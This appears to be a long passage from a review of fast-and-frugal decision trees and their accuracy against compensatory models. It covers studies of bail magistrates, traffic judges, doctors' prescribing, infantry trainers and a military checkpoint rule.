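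Support vector machines outperformed fast-and-frugal trees by only about one percentage point on the same eight data sets. The trees used fewer than two cues per case on average, so this is a strong result for such simple models.

The averages, however, don't show how often each method won. Random forests beat the trees on seven of the ten data sets, by one to four points each time. The trees made up the difference on the other three, mainly through a 12-point lead on the audiology data. Regularised regression also beat the trees on seven data sets and tied on one. Either method would therefore be a better bet than the trees on a new data set, though the expected margin is small.

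The study's design probably helped the trees a little. Ifan builds and chooses its trees by balanced accuracy, the measure the study used to score every method. The other methods ran with their default settings, which mostly favour a high percentage of correct answers. This difference matters most when one answer is rare. Only 16% of cases in the yeast data were positive, and the trees had one of their two outright wins there, scoring 0.74 against 0.71 for the next best method. Phillips and colleagues do not claim that their results would hold for other measures.

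The smallest data set, with 34 cases for fitting and 280 cues, most resembles a study of one expert. Plain logistic regression scored 0.52 there, hardly better than guessing, and the tree scored 0.66. But regularised regression scored 0.70 and naïve Bayes 0.71. Beating plain regression in a small sample is therefore weak evidence for a tree's structure, because a regression that guards against overfitting may beat the tree.

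Studies in other fields have had mixed results. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, report that trees of at most five lines predicted software defects better than the leading methods for that task. Forbes, Kiselev and Skerratt (2025), in *Potential of fast and frugal trees in factor investing*, predicted returns on S&P 500 shares from 2010 to 2024. They found that logistic regression outperformed both the tree and ordinary linear regression, but they call the tree a worthy competitor whose predictions were consistent across sectors.

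Single trees can also predict less accurately than other methods on psychological data. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019), which used data on chronic depression, students' grades and substance use, random forests predicted best and single decision trees worst, with a regularised regression in between. The study tested ordinary decision trees, so the result applies only indirectly to fast-and-frugal trees, which have fewer ways to overfit.

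### Very small training sets

Simple models should do relatively well when there is little data to learn from. In Luan and colleagues' simulations, the ideal observer needed about 200 cases before it outperformed the trees. Woike and colleagues used real data sets of 62 to 768 patients and fitted their models to 15%, 50% or 85% of the patients in each. The 15% training sets therefore contained between 9 and 115 patients.

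No method can beat memorising the answer for each combination of cues on the training set itself, but memorising suffered most when the training set was small. On new patients, naïve Bayes gave about five percentage points more correct answers than memorising did at every training set size. Every method gained more when the training set grew from 15% to 50% than when it grew from 50% to 85%.

Woike and colleagues did not include logistic regression, but they report a study by Kathryn Laskey and Laura Martignon (2014) that did, on the same 11 data sets. When fitted to 15% of the patients, a variant of the zig-zag tree predicted better than both logistic regression and ordinary decision trees. Naïve Bayes beat these two methods at all three training-set sizes, including 90% of the patients.

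Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, found a similar advantage for tallying, a simple model that uses every cue, this time in choices between two options, such as which of two cities is larger. Across 63 data sets, they compared tallying with Take The Best, a single cue, logistic regression and ordinary decision trees. Tallying was generally the most accurate when the models could learn from only a few pairs. When half of the objects were used for fitting, logistic regression was the most accurate, with 74.7% correct, followed by ordinary decision trees (74.6%), Take The Best (74.3%), the single cue (73.4%) and tallying (72.5%).

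Tallying does well after a few examples because it only has to learn which way each cue points. If a cue points to the right answer in 80% of pairs, a learner who has seen one pair has the cue's direction right with a probability of 0.8, and will decide the next pair correctly with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After three pairs, a learner who goes by the majority has the direction right with a probability of about 0.90 and the next decision right with a probability of 0.74, where the maximum is 0.80 however many pairs the learner sees.

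Şimşek and Buckmann also tested two ways of ordering the cues, similar to those used by ifan and dfan. Take The Best ranks each cue once, on all the pairs. A "greedy" version ranks the remaining cues again after each step, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. On the training data, the greedy order was always the best possible one or very close to it. But on new pairs, Take The Best's order did at least as well at every size of training set in 57 of the 63 data sets. The greedy order was better at some sizes and never worse in only four. In the other two, it did worse at first and better as the training set grew. The result supports the advice to use ifan for small samples, though it comes from choices between pairs and not from trees.

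### When trees should lose

Trees rely on a few cues, so they should do badly when many cues matter equally and each is weak. Phillips and colleagues give the example of ten cues with equal weights in a logistic formula. The sum of the cues predicts the outcome much better than any single cue does, and a regression with enough training cases can learn to use it. If the weights are instead 100, 50, 25 and so on, a tree that uses only the first few cues loses little accuracy.

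The loss can be large. Suppose an expert looks at nine unrelated findings, each present in half the cases, and says yes when at least five are present. The best single cue matches 64% of the expert's decisions. The best three-cue tree, a zig-zag, matches 68%, and extending the zig-zag to all nine cues raises this only to 69%. A tally with a threshold of five matches every decision. More data would not close this gap, because a fast-and-frugal tree cannot represent the expert's rule.

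Woike, Hoffrage and Petty (2015), in *Picking Profitable Investments*, used a simulation to test the effect of the weights. Imaginary investors saw 1,024 business plans, usually with eight cues each, and learned from the outcomes which plans to fund. They used a fast-and-frugal tree, a tally, logistic regression or an ordinary decision tree. One in five plans succeeded. Investors gained half their stake if a plan they funded succeeded and lost all of it if the plan failed.

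When the cues had equal weights, the tally did best, and investors using the fast-and-frugal tree funded only 2.5 plans on average because no single cue was good enough to justify an investment. With moderately unequal weights, they funded 2.0 plans on average and lost money. With steeply falling weights, they funded 104 plans, and the tree had the highest return per investment of the four methods, while the tally had the lowest. Logistic regression was always close to the best method but never did best itself. The simulation measured profit, which false alarms reduce heavily, so the tree's failures might look less severe if measured by balanced accuracy.

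A study of experts is concerned with the weights the expert uses, which may differ from the weights that would best predict the outcome. A researcher who suspects that an expert counts findings should include a tally among the models. Because a tally has no weights to estimate, it can match such a policy after fewer judgements than a regression needs.

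## Bail and traffic courts: the main test and the dispute over it

Dhami's research on English magistrates was the first to compare a fast-and-frugal rule with compensatory rules on the yes-or-no decisions of working professionals.

When an English court adjourns a criminal case, magistrates decide what happens to the defendant in the meantime. They can grant unconditional bail, grant bail with conditions such as a curfew, or hold the defendant in custody. Most magistrates are unpaid lay people who sit in twos or threes, and a few are salaried lawyers who sit alone. Dhami reduced the three options to a yes-or-no criterion by counting conditional bail and custody as punitive and unconditional bail as non-punitive.

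### The paper cases

Dhami and Peter Ayton published the first study in 2001. They sent 270 booklets of invented cases to 51 randomly chosen courts, and 81 magistrates responded. Each case gave nine cues. Five described the defendant: gender, race, age, community ties, and previous convictions and bail record. The other four were the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the prosecution's case, the prosecution's request about bail, and the police's earlier decision. Using every combination of cue values would have required 7,776 cases, so Dhami and Ayton chose a training set of 27 in which the cues were uncorrelated. Seven other cases formed the testing set.

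For each magistrate they fitted the matching heuristic, which predicts a punitive decision as soon as one cue shows its critical value, and two compensatory rules. One was Franklin's rule, named after Benjamin Franklin, who recommended weighing the reasons for and against a decision in two columns. It works as follows:

1. **Weights.** For each yes-or-no cue, the analyst calculates how often the magistrate was punitive when the cue had one value and how often when it had the other. The larger of the two shares is the cue's weight.
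2. **Score.** In each case, the analyst adds up the weights of all cues whose value is coded 1.
3. **Threshold.** The threshold is the average score over the training set. The rule predicts a punitive decision for any case that reaches it.

Dhami works through the case of an 18-year-old Asian man with strong community ties and a clean record, charged with a moderately serious offence. The prosecution had asked for conditions, and the police had released him on a surety (a guarantee that he would appear in court). Four of the nine cues had the value 1: race (weight 0.67), offence (0.78), the prosecution's request (0.72) and the police decision (0.67). The score was 2.84, below this magistrate's threshold of 3.52, so Franklin's rule predicted unconditional bail, but the magistrate had made a punitive decision. The matching heuristic for the same magistrate predicted the decision correctly using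 only the seriousness of the offence.

The other compensatory rule, Dawes' rule, is a tally of the cues that point towards a punitive decision. The average percentages of decisions that the models matched were:

| Model | Training set | Testing set | Testing set, punitive decisions | Testing set, non-punitive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching heuristic | 74.0 | 65.6 | 71.6 | 50.5 |
| Franklin's rule | 73.6 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 65.3 |
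| Dawes' rule | 69.4 | 63.0 | 55.8 | 88.9 |

On the testing set, the heuristic beat Franklin's rule by just over six percentage points, which is less than half a case out of seven. The direct comparison between these two models was statistically significant, but an overall test of all three was not. For 57 of the 81 magistrates, the model that did best on the testing set was not the one that had done best on the training set.

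The three models may all have failed to beat a rule that ignores the cues. The heuristic and Dawes' rule have overall testing scores much closer to their scores for punitive decisions than to their scores for non-punitive ones, which suggests that most decisions on these seven cases were punitive. If 70% of the decisions were punitive, always predicting a punitive decision would have beaten all three models.

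The heuristic needed only one cue for 61 of the 81 magistrates, but the cue varied between them. The most common cues were the defendant's record and the seriousness of the offence, each used by somewhat more than a fifth of magistrates.

### 342 decisions in court

Magistrates judging the paper cases had complete information and no queue of waiting defendants. For a second study, Dhami and an assistant observed hearings in two London courts between November 1997 and February 1998. They recorded 342 bail decisions, 159 in Court A (outer London) and 183 in Court B (inner London). They noted up to 25 cues for each hearing, including any in the written papers that the magistrates saw. Since the same magistrates seldom sat together for long, Dhami modelled each court as a whole.

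Dhami split each court's decisions at random into halves ten times, fitting the models to one half and testing them on the other. (The thesis describes testing sets of 60 cases, but the percentages it gives for individual trees match halves.) An article in the journal Psychological Science reported the results in 2003. The table gives average percentages of decisions matched, with the figures for punitive and non-punitive decisions taken from the thesis:

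| Court and model | Training set | Testing set | Training set, punitive decisions | Training set, non-punitive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, matching heuristic | 95.4 | 91.8 | 99.5 | 92.5 |
| A, Franklin's rule | 89.1 | 86.3 | 93.5 | 86.4 |
| B, matching heuristic | 91.6 | 85.4 | 95.5 | 86.1 |
| B, Franklin's rule | 82.3 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 87.3 |

(For Franklin's rule on Court A's testing sets, the thesis prints 80.4% instead of the article's 86.3%.)

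These scores are far above the baseline of always predicting the more common decision. That would match 59% of decisions in Court A, where most defendants got unconditional bail, and 54% in Court B, where most did not. On new cases, the heuristic matched about four more decisions out of 79 than Franklin's rule in Court A, and about 11 more out of 91 in Court B. In Court B's training cases, the heuristic's advantage came entirely from punitive decisions.

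In Court B, however, the heuristic's testing scores varied much more than those of Franklin's rule, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points over the ten splits compared with 4.9. Because no score can exceed 100%, ten scores with the heuristic's average and spread must include at least one of about 55% or lower, so in at least one split the heuristic did hardly better than calling every decision punitive.

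The training scores support the same conclusion. The thesis gives their standard deviation in Court B as 12.8 points, but the article gives 2.8. The larger figure is more plausible, because the thesis also reports a standard deviation of 28.9 points for the non-punitive decisions alone, and these made up almost half the cases. Nine splits near 96% and one near 55% would produce the reported average and spread. So the fitting method probably found a very good rule most of the time but occasionally a useless one. Dhami did not test the differences between models for significance, because there were only ten results for each.

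### "Passing the buck"

To illustrate the heuristic, Dhami chose one typical tree for each court. The tree for Court A has three questions:

1. Did the prosecution ask for conditions or oppose bail? If yes, punitive. If no, go on.
2. Did a previous court impose conditions or custody? If yes, punitive. If no or unknown, go on.
3. Did the police impose conditions or custody? If yes, punitive. If no or unknown, unconditional bail.

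This tree matched 77 of 80 decisions in its training set and 75 of 79 in its testing set. In all four testing errors, the tree predicted a punitive decision but the magistrates granted unconditional bail. The tree for Court B starts with whether the defendant has a previous conviction for a similar offence, then uses the decisions of the police and the previous court. It matched 88 of 92 training decisions and 84 of 91 testing decisions.

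All three cues for Court A, and two of the three for Court B, are requests or decisions other people had made about the same defendant. The 2003 article interpreted this as "passing the buck", with magistrates going along with the police, the prosecution and earlier benches instead of assessing the defendant themselves. But when about half of the magistrates answered a questionnaire about the information they considered important, none mentioned the police decision. In Court A, two mentioned the prosecution's request and two mentioned the previous court's decision.

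The magistrates' decisions are strongly linked to these cues. When both observers recorded the same 26 hearings, they agreed every time on what the prosecution had requested. Dhami cites earlier work by the criminologist Anthea Hucklesby, who found that magistrates agreed with the prosecution's request 95% of the time.

However, magistrates who agree with the police and prosecution are not necessarily deferring to them, because all three look at many of the same facts. In these courts, the police decision was substantially correlated with the defendant's previous convictions and bail record, and with the prosecution's request. A bench that weighed the facts independently could therefore reach the same decision as the prosecution in most cases. When the prosecution does not object to bail, the bench may also have little left to decide.

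The law also explains some of the agreement with earlier courts. A defendant has the right to only two fully argued bail applications, and the court can choose whether to hear more. A bench that repeats the previous bench's decision may simply be treating the matter as settled.

Missing information affected which cues the heuristic could use. Magistrates heard nothing about previous convictions in about three quarters of the hearings, and nothing about the defendant's bail record in four fifths. In Court B, the police decision and the previous-conviction cue used in the court's tree were each unknown in 136 of the 183 hearings. At least 89 hearings must have lacked both, and in those the tree relied entirely on the previous court's decision.

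The paper cases partly test whether magistrates defer to the prosecution or the police, because the prosecution's request and the police decision were uncorrelated with the facts in those cases. According to the heuristic, about 20% of the magistrates used the prosecution's request and 16% the police decision, so most did not simply follow either one. Magistrates may defer more in a crowded courtroom, but the courtroom observations cannot show whether they deferred or agreed.

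### Bröder's objection

Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, applied the 2001 study's procedure to simulated data and found that the conclusions drawn from it were not valid. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges’ decisions*, explain that the objection is that the matching heuristic had an extra free parameter, K, the number of cues it uses. The analyst adjusts K to fit the decisions, whereas Franklin's rule always uses all the cues.

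Dhami (2003) states that the two models had equal numbers of parameters. The counts can be matched by pairing the threshold of Franklin's rule with K, the number of cues in the other model. But the analyst chooses the K that fits best, while the threshold is set at the average score even if another threshold would reproduce more decisions.

Testing on new cases removes the part of this advantage that comes from fitting chance patterns, but another part can remain. If a magistrate is punitive in 25 of 27 cases, the heuristic, with several cues, can predict a punitive decision for nearly everyone and match about 93% of the decisions. Franklin's rule predicts a punitive decision only for cases with at least an average score, usually around half of them, so it matches little more than half of this magistrate's decisions. The magistrate will probably be strict in the testing cases too, so the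 heuristic would keep its advantage there.

The 2001 study contains evidence of this handicap. On the training set, Franklin's rule matched 75.8% of punitive decisions and 78.8% of non-punitive ones, but only 73.6% overall. These are averages over magistrates, and the overall figure can be lower than the other two only if the rule tended to do worse on whichever kind of decision a magistrate made more often. Fitting a separate threshold to each magistrate's training cases would have reduced the problem.

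The heuristic, by contrast, fitted best for magistrates who often departed from their colleagues' most common decision, with a correlation of 0.74 on the training set and 0.45 on the testing set. One-sided decisions may explain part of this result, because a magistrate who imposes conditions on nearly everybody would often depart from colleagues and also be easy for the heuristic to match.

### Two traffic judges

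Leiser and Schatzberg repeated the comparison with 639 closed cases from a traffic court in a large Israeli town. One judge had decided 351 of them and another 288. Leiser and Schatzberg attended about 60 trials to learn what the judges paid attention to, and then coded 11 cues, including whether the offence was especially serious, whether anyone had been hurt, and whether the defendant had come to court. The judges declined to discuss how they decided.

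The criterion was harder to define than in the bail studies, because a sentence could combine a fine, a suspended licence and a prison term, which the judges treated as partly interchangeable. Leiser and Schatzberg asked four traffic lawyers to rate the severity of 54 combinations, but the lawyers disagreed too much for an average to be useful. Two statistical methods for finding the weights also failed. Leiser and Schatzberg then added the three parts with equal weight and classed the half of the sentences with the higher totals as punitive.

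They then fitted each version of the models to a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. Since they had split the sentences at the median, always giving the same answer would match about 50% of them.

First they examined how to choose a cue's critical value. Suppose a judge has severely punished 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women. Dhami's definition, the absolute method, takes the value with the larger number of punitive decisions, which here is "male". The relative method takes the value with the larger share of punitive decisions, which is "female" (90% against 75%). The relative method gives a rule that applies to fewer defendants than the absolute method's rule but is right more often.

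In the traffic data, the relative method matched 61% of new decisions and the absolute method 57%. The relative method also used more cues, because the heuristic settled fewer cases at the first cue. Dhami's version of the heuristic was therefore not the strongest available.

Leiser and Schatzberg also added combinations of cues. One judge had severely punished 25 of 28 Arab defendants who did not appear in court, compared with fewer than half of the defendants in each of the other three groups formed by ethnicity and attendance. The other judge showed no such patterns. Adding the combinations raised the heuristic's average fit from 59% to 60%.

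They also varied the compensatory model. One version followed Franklin's rule and used all the cues. To meet Bröder's objection, they let the number of cues vary in another version, as it does in the heuristic. They also tried weighting each cue by the difference between the shares of punitive decisions at its two values. If a judge is punitive in 30% of cases with one value and 50% with the other, the weight is 0.20 instead of 0.50.

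Letting the number of cues vary in the weighted model did not improve its predictions of new decisions. The model fitted the training cases better but lost more accuracy on the testing cases, so the extra parameter gave little advantage in these data. This does not rule out an advantage in the bail studies, because the median split had made the two kinds of decision equally common here, and a model could gain little by adjusting to a strict or lenient judge.

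The best versions of the two models both matched around 60% of new decisions. The weighted model was slightly ahead, but not significantly. It did beat the heuristic significantly when the heuristic used the absolute method and the weighted model used difference weights. The heuristic needed far fewer cues, with an average maximum of 1.7, against 6.1 to 8.9 for the weighted models that could choose. (In an earlier set of runs, the same version of the heuristic had averaged 3.3. The article does not explain the change.)

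The significance tests treat the 50 runs as separate results, although all reuse the same 639 cases. A single test on that many cases would have a margin of error of about four percentage points around a fit of 60%. Small differences between versions may therefore be due to chance in this sample, and either model could be a few points better than the other in general.

### Why the results differ

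The heuristic matched 92% and 85% of new bail decisions in the two London courts but only about 60% of traffic sentences, probably mainly because of the cues. The bail cues included the prosecution's request and earlier bail decisions, which are other people's answers to nearly the same question that the magistrates faced, whereas the traffic cues included nothing comparable. The best single traffic cue was the seriousness of the offence. One judge was punitive in 73% of serious cases and the other in 57%, while for most other cues the rate was close to 50%.

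A single dominant cue also favours a rule that can stop at that cue. Franklin's rule is particularly bad at exploiting such a cue, because its weights cannot fall to zero. Suppose an expert says yes whenever one particular cue is present and no otherwise, and the analyst has also recorded 24 irrelevant cues. All the cues are unrelated, and each is present in half the cases. The important cue gets a weight of 1, and each irrelevant cue gets about 0.5, because the expert says yes half the time whether that cue is present or not. Together, the irrelevant cues often outweigh the important one, so Franklin's rule matches only about 65% of the decisions. The heuristic would match all of them, as would a compensatory model with difference weights and enough cases to estimate them. Franklin's rule could therefore lose even if the expert's policy were easy to express as a weighted sum.

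Dhami's worked example also scores gender in the wrong direction. It codes men as 0, so only women add points to the score. But the gender weight, 0.72, must come from the 18 male defendants in the training set, since no share of the nine women rounds to 0.72. This magistrate was therefore harder on men. If the actual calculations followed the example, Franklin's rule counted some cues in the wrong direction. Dawes' rule avoids this mistake by giving points for whichever value the magistrate treated more punitively, and it did better than Franklin's rule on the paper study's testing set.

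Splitting the punishments at the median must also have lowered the fit in the traffic court, because it put nearly identical sentences on opposite sides of a line that the judge never drew. The equal weights in the severity index add more error. If the index had a correlation of 0.8 with severity as the judge saw it, and both were normally distributed, the two would place a sentence in the same half only about 80% of the time, so even a perfect model of the judge's own view would miss about a fifth of the cases. The bail studies also lost information by grouping curfews with custody, but they separated both from unconditional bail, which is a distinct legal decision.

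The difference between modelling a court and modelling a person is harder to assess. Court A's decisions came from 25 benches and Court B's from 33. If those benches had followed different policies, pooling their decisions should have made them harder to predict, yet the models fitted the courts much better than they fitted individual magistrates judging cases on paper. Dhami suggests that groups may decide more consistently than individuals, but could not test this because no case came up twice.

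Pooling may have mattered more in the traffic study, though the article does not make clear whether each run combined the two judges' cases. The strength of the 11 cues' associations with punishment was almost uncorrelated between the two judges (0.07), so a single model of both would have fitted neither well. The judges were also professionals passing sentence, whereas most of the bail magistrates were lay people making a temporary decision.

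Neither research team compared the heuristic with a fitted regression, the standard model in judgement analysis. Dhami had too few cases per cue in the paper study and too much missing information in the courts, and relied on earlier findings that simple weighted sums usually predict about as well as regression. That may be true with sensible weights, but Franklin's rule weights cues poorly when many of them are irrelevant. Leiser and Schatzberg had around 320 training cases for their 11 cues and two or three combinations, enough for a logistic regression of both judges' decisions together. Franklin's rule has remained in use as the compensatory model for comparison. *Simply criminal* (Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh, 2011), for example, used it in modelling how 40 burglars judged from photographs whether anyone was at home.

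## Doctors, soldiers and other experts

Two studies of doctors included regression, which the bail and traffic studies had left out. Dhami and Harries (2001), in *Fast and frugal versus regression models of human judgement*, compared it with the matching heuristic as a model of how doctors prescribe lipid-lowering drugs, which reduce cholesterol. The heuristic predicted the doctors about as well as regression did. Smith and Gilhooly (2006), in *Regression versus fast and frugal models of decision-making*, made the same kind of comparison for the treatment of depression. The simple model again did about as well, according to Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020), in *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making*. (They wrongly say the same of the bail studies.)

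The two kinds of model often make the same predictions, so when they perform equally well, the result is weak evidence of how doctors combine information. It does suggest that a few cues are enough to predict most prescriptions.

### Prescribing for high cholesterol

A doctor who considers a lipid-lowering drug has to weigh the patient's risk of heart disease against the cost and side effects of years of treatment. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, studied this decision with 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth. Each doctor saw the same 130 imaginary patients on a computer, with 13 nearly uncorrelated cues per patient, and marked the likelihood of prescribing on a line from 0 to 100%. For the 33 doctors with usable answers, the researchers fitted a separate regression to each doctor's ratings. They also asked the doctors afterwards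 how much each cue had mattered. The results for eight of the cues were:

| Cue | Doctors with a significant weight (of 33) | Doctors who said it mattered (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 34 |
| Diabetes | 22 | 31 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 16 | 27 |
| Smoking | 14 | 30 |
| Age | 10 | 26 |
| High blood pressure | 8 | 32 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 6 | 28 |

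On average, 4.2 of the 13 cues had significant weights in a doctor's regression, but doctors believed they had used 9.9. Part of this gap may arise because the regressions would often miss a cue that the doctor used only slightly. With 130 cases, a weight must exceed about 0.13 to be significant if the cues explain half the variation in a doctor's ratings. Cholesterol, by comparison, had an average weight of 0.38.

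A doctor's policy can rely on four cues and still be compensatory, and the average weights do little to show whether it is. Cholesterol (0.38) slightly outweighs the next two cues combined, the patient's attitude (0.17) and diabetes (0.15), but all the other cues together outweigh cholesterol. The weights are also averages over doctors who disagreed a good deal, as their ratings of the 130 patients scored only 0.25 on a measure of agreement from 0 to 1.

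The doctors disagreed most sharply about smokers. Eleven were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers, three were more likely, and 19 showed no significant effect. Some said that treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient smoked, and others withheld the drug to put pressure on the patient to stop. A single tree for all the doctors would have to treat smoking either as a reason to prescribe or as a reason not to, and would misrepresent any doctor with the opposite policy. Studies of prescribing therefore need to fit a separate model to each doctor.

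Fitting the matching heuristic to ratings like these takes more preparation than fitting a regression. The analyst has to choose how high a likelihood rating must be to count as a decision to prescribe. Cholesterol took 16 different values, with only about eight patients at each. That is too few to show reliably which value goes with prescribing, so the analyst also has to group the values, and the grouping can affect the fit.

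*Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* reports even fewer cues per doctor. In it, 38 doctors judged 40 cases with eight cues each, and most used two or three. This low count does not show that these doctors used less information, because a study with 40 cases is less able to detect weak cues than one with 130. Coronary heart disease had the most influence, followed by cholesterol. Yet one doctor in four did not use coronary heart disease, although the guidelines called for drugs in all 12 cases that had it. Unlike the Plymouth doctors, these doctors understood their own strategies well. The shorter list of cues may have made this easier.

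### When the heuristic points a cue the wrong way

Later work did not fully support the finding that the matching heuristic and regression performed equally well. Backlund, Bring and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Fast and Frugal Modeling in Relation to Regression Analysis*, reanalysed two studies of doctors, one on drugs for high cholesterol and the other on diagnosing heart failure. Logistic regression fitted the doctors' judgements slightly better than the matching heuristic did.

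They also found that in the drug task the heuristic often used the most important cues in the opposite direction to the treatment guidelines. This happens because of the absolute method of choosing critical values, a weakness that Leiser and Schatzberg described in their traffic study. When most patients in a sample have no heart disease, most prescriptions may go to them even if the doctor is more likely to treat patients who have it. The fitted model then uses the absence of heart disease as a reason to prescribe.

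Backlund and colleagues corrected the fitting method by taking into account how common each cue value was. Their extended heuristic fitted significantly better than the original in the drug task, and its most important cues no longer tended to contradict the guidelines. Readers of the original model might have concluded that the doctors were going against the guidelines, when the problem was the fitting method.

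The claim that the heuristic needs fewer cues also held only partly. It used significantly fewer cues than regression in the heart-failure task. In the drug task, which model used fewer depended on the significance level the analyst set for including a cue in the regression, because a stricter level admits fewer cues from the same judgements.

### Prescribing for depression

In *Factors influencing prescribing decisions in the treatment of depression*, Smith, Gilhooly and Walker (2003) used the lens model to study how 40 family doctors in the Grampian region of Scotland each made treatment decisions for 20 written cases. The doctors prescribed antidepressants more often than the guidelines recommended. The guidelines put more emphasis on how long the symptoms had lasted, while the doctors also gave weight to thoughts of suicide, disturbed sleep and the patient's preferred treatment. The doctors'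 policies varied considerably.

With only 20 cases per doctor, an ordinary regression is likely to overfit, and a simple model could match it on new cases for that reason alone.

*Using CART to identify prescribing patterns for cardiovascular disease* applies ordinary classification trees to the prescription records of Australian family doctors, to find out whether the doctors follow guidelines based on a patient's overall risk or respond to individual risk factors. It uses trees because many clinical guidelines are themselves hierarchical and non-linear. This makes any tree that fits doctors' decisions well harder to interpret, because the doctors may be following a written rule of that shape rather than a shortcut they developed through experience.

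### Infantry decisions

Banks and colleagues derived a three-cue heuristic from the judgements of six trainers at the British Army's Infantry Battle School. The task, a typical one for a platoon commander, was to secure a road junction so that a convoy could pass safely. From training materials and the advice of a former officer, the researchers chose 14 cues, such as the strength of the enemy, and gave each a favourable and an unfavourable value. They then wrote 32 briefings in which the cues were uncorrelated. For each briefing, the trainers rated attacking, defending, withdrawing and calling for external fire, each on a scale from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 6 (definitely correct).

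The researchers used regression to find the most influential cues for each action. They averaged the six trainers' ratings and sorted the averages into strong, medium and weak support. They started with the most influential cue, gave each cue value the trainers' most common answer, and added cues until the match stopped improving much or the rule became too complicated.

Three cues were enough to model the trainers' decisions about all four actions: whether the platoon had a good approach, how strong the enemy was, and whether civilians were present. Two or three of these cues matched the trainers' answers in 78% of scenarios for each of attacking, defending and withdrawing. The civilian cue alone matched 97% of their answers about calling in fire. The claim that the heuristic predicts about 80% of expert decisions is based on these figures.

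"Predicts" is too strong a word, because the researchers measured the match on the same 32 scenarios they used to build the heuristic. This leaves a lot of room for overfitting. There are 364 ways to choose three cues out of 14, and three yes-or-no cues divide the scenarios into eight groups. If each group has four scenarios, at least two must share one of the three possible answers. A rule that gives each group its most common answer would therefore match at least half the scenarios even if the cues were irrelevant. The researchers also don't report a score for always choosing the most common answer, so the 97% in particular is hard to judge.

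The heuristic also does not describe any individual trainer. Averaging six ratings removes much of the disagreement and inconsistency, so the average may be easier to predict than one person's ratings. Banks and colleagues report that the order of the three cues made no difference to the match. They ordered the cues by importance across all the decisions, so the order in the published tree is not evidence that the trainers considered their approach before the enemy.

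Other research on commanders suggests a different account, the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision making, in which experienced people recognise a type of situation and recall what one usually does in it. Banks and colleagues cite a 1997 study that classified 60% of the strategies in a command exercise as recognition-primed and only 2% as classical decision making. Interviews in this tradition typically find that experts use more cues than a fast-and-frugal tree contains. The infantry study's results do not show which account is right, because a commander who recognises a situation as a whole might still give answers that can largely be reproduced from three cues.

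### Training junior officers to use the heuristic

The same study included a randomised trial with 58 officer cadets and junior officers, who had served for a year and a half on average and had no operational experience. All judged three scenarios, and later another three. In between, one group was assigned a training session of about two hours, in which they learned the heuristic by heart and practised on one problem. The control group used the army's standard method, a sequence of analytical steps that the participants had already learned.

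Accuracy meant how close ratings were to the six trainers' average on the six-point scale. The trained group's average error fell from 1.09 to 0.98 points, and the control group's fell from 1.13 to 1.06. The difference between the groups after training was not significant. If the groups were equal in size, the final scores are compatible with the trained group being anywhere from about 0.06 points less accurate than the control group to about 0.22 points more accurate. A large loss of accuracy is therefore unlikely.

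The trained group also reported lower mental demand (p = 0.049), but the groups did not differ significantly in time pressure, effort, self-rated performance or overall workload. The researchers had predicted the effect on mental demand, which makes it more credible than one chance result out of five, but it is only just significant. The control group also worked through both sets of scenarios without a break, because the army's instructors did not want half the trainees to miss the session. Fatigue may have made the second set feel harder.

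The test also favoured the heuristic because its six scenarios came from the 32 used to produce the heuristic, and answers were scored against the ratings of the trainers who had supplied it. Officers who memorised the rule were, in effect, learning a summary of the answers. The trial shows that people with some training can learn the rule in an afternoon and apply it from memory without an obvious loss. The rule has not been tested in other missions or against outcomes in the field.

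### A tree for military checkpoints

Soldiers at a checkpoint have seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a suicide bomber. Niklas Keller and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos published a tree for this decision in 2016, based on interviews with military personnel about how they carry out the task. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, describe it as follows:

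1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If yes, not hostile. If no, go on.
2. Is the vehicle slowing down or stopping? If no, hostile. If yes, go on.
3. Are there other signs of a threat, such as a warning from intelligence? If yes, hostile. If no, not hostile.

If "hostile" is the positive answer, the tree has a negative exit followed by a positive one, like a short version of START. It classifies a vehicle as hostile only if the driver is alone and at least one of the other two signs is present, so swapping the second and third questions would not change any decision.

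The tree is meant to predict the threat, not the soldiers' behaviour. Soldiers needed help because, in more than 1,000 reports from checkpoints in Afghanistan, 204 civilians were injured or killed and soldiers had not averted a single suicide attack by vehicle. The tree produced 60% fewer false alarms than unaided soldiers.

That figure needs a matching figure for misses, which the 2026 article does not give. Real attacks are so rare in such records that even a tree with no misses might have been tested on only a handful of them. An attacker who knew the rule could also get past the first question by bringing a passenger.

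The tree's cues came from interviews with soldiers, but it produced fewer false alarms than soldiers did because it made different decisions. It therefore does not describe what they actually did.

### Are such trees easier to learn?

Supporters of fast-and-frugal trees often call them transparent, meaning that people can easily understand, remember and apply them. Keller and colleagues tested this with 186 people, nearly all without military experience. One group received the checkpoint tree. Another received a complete tree, which requires answers to all three questions before every decision and so has eight endings. The third group received a table listing the risk for each of the eight combinations of answers, with the instruction to shoot if the risk was above 50%. All three aids lead to the same decisions.

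After three minutes of study, participants watched simulated vehicles approach and had to classify each one before it arrived. A vehicle took about 17 seconds to arrive if it did not slow down and 28 if it did. Participants continued until they had classified each of the eight combinations correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. About 12 to 15 minutes later, they had to reproduce their aid from memory in an unexpected test.

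| | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trials needed | 47.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median time spent reading feedback | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Mean error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Mean score in the memory test | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| Participants with perfect recall | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

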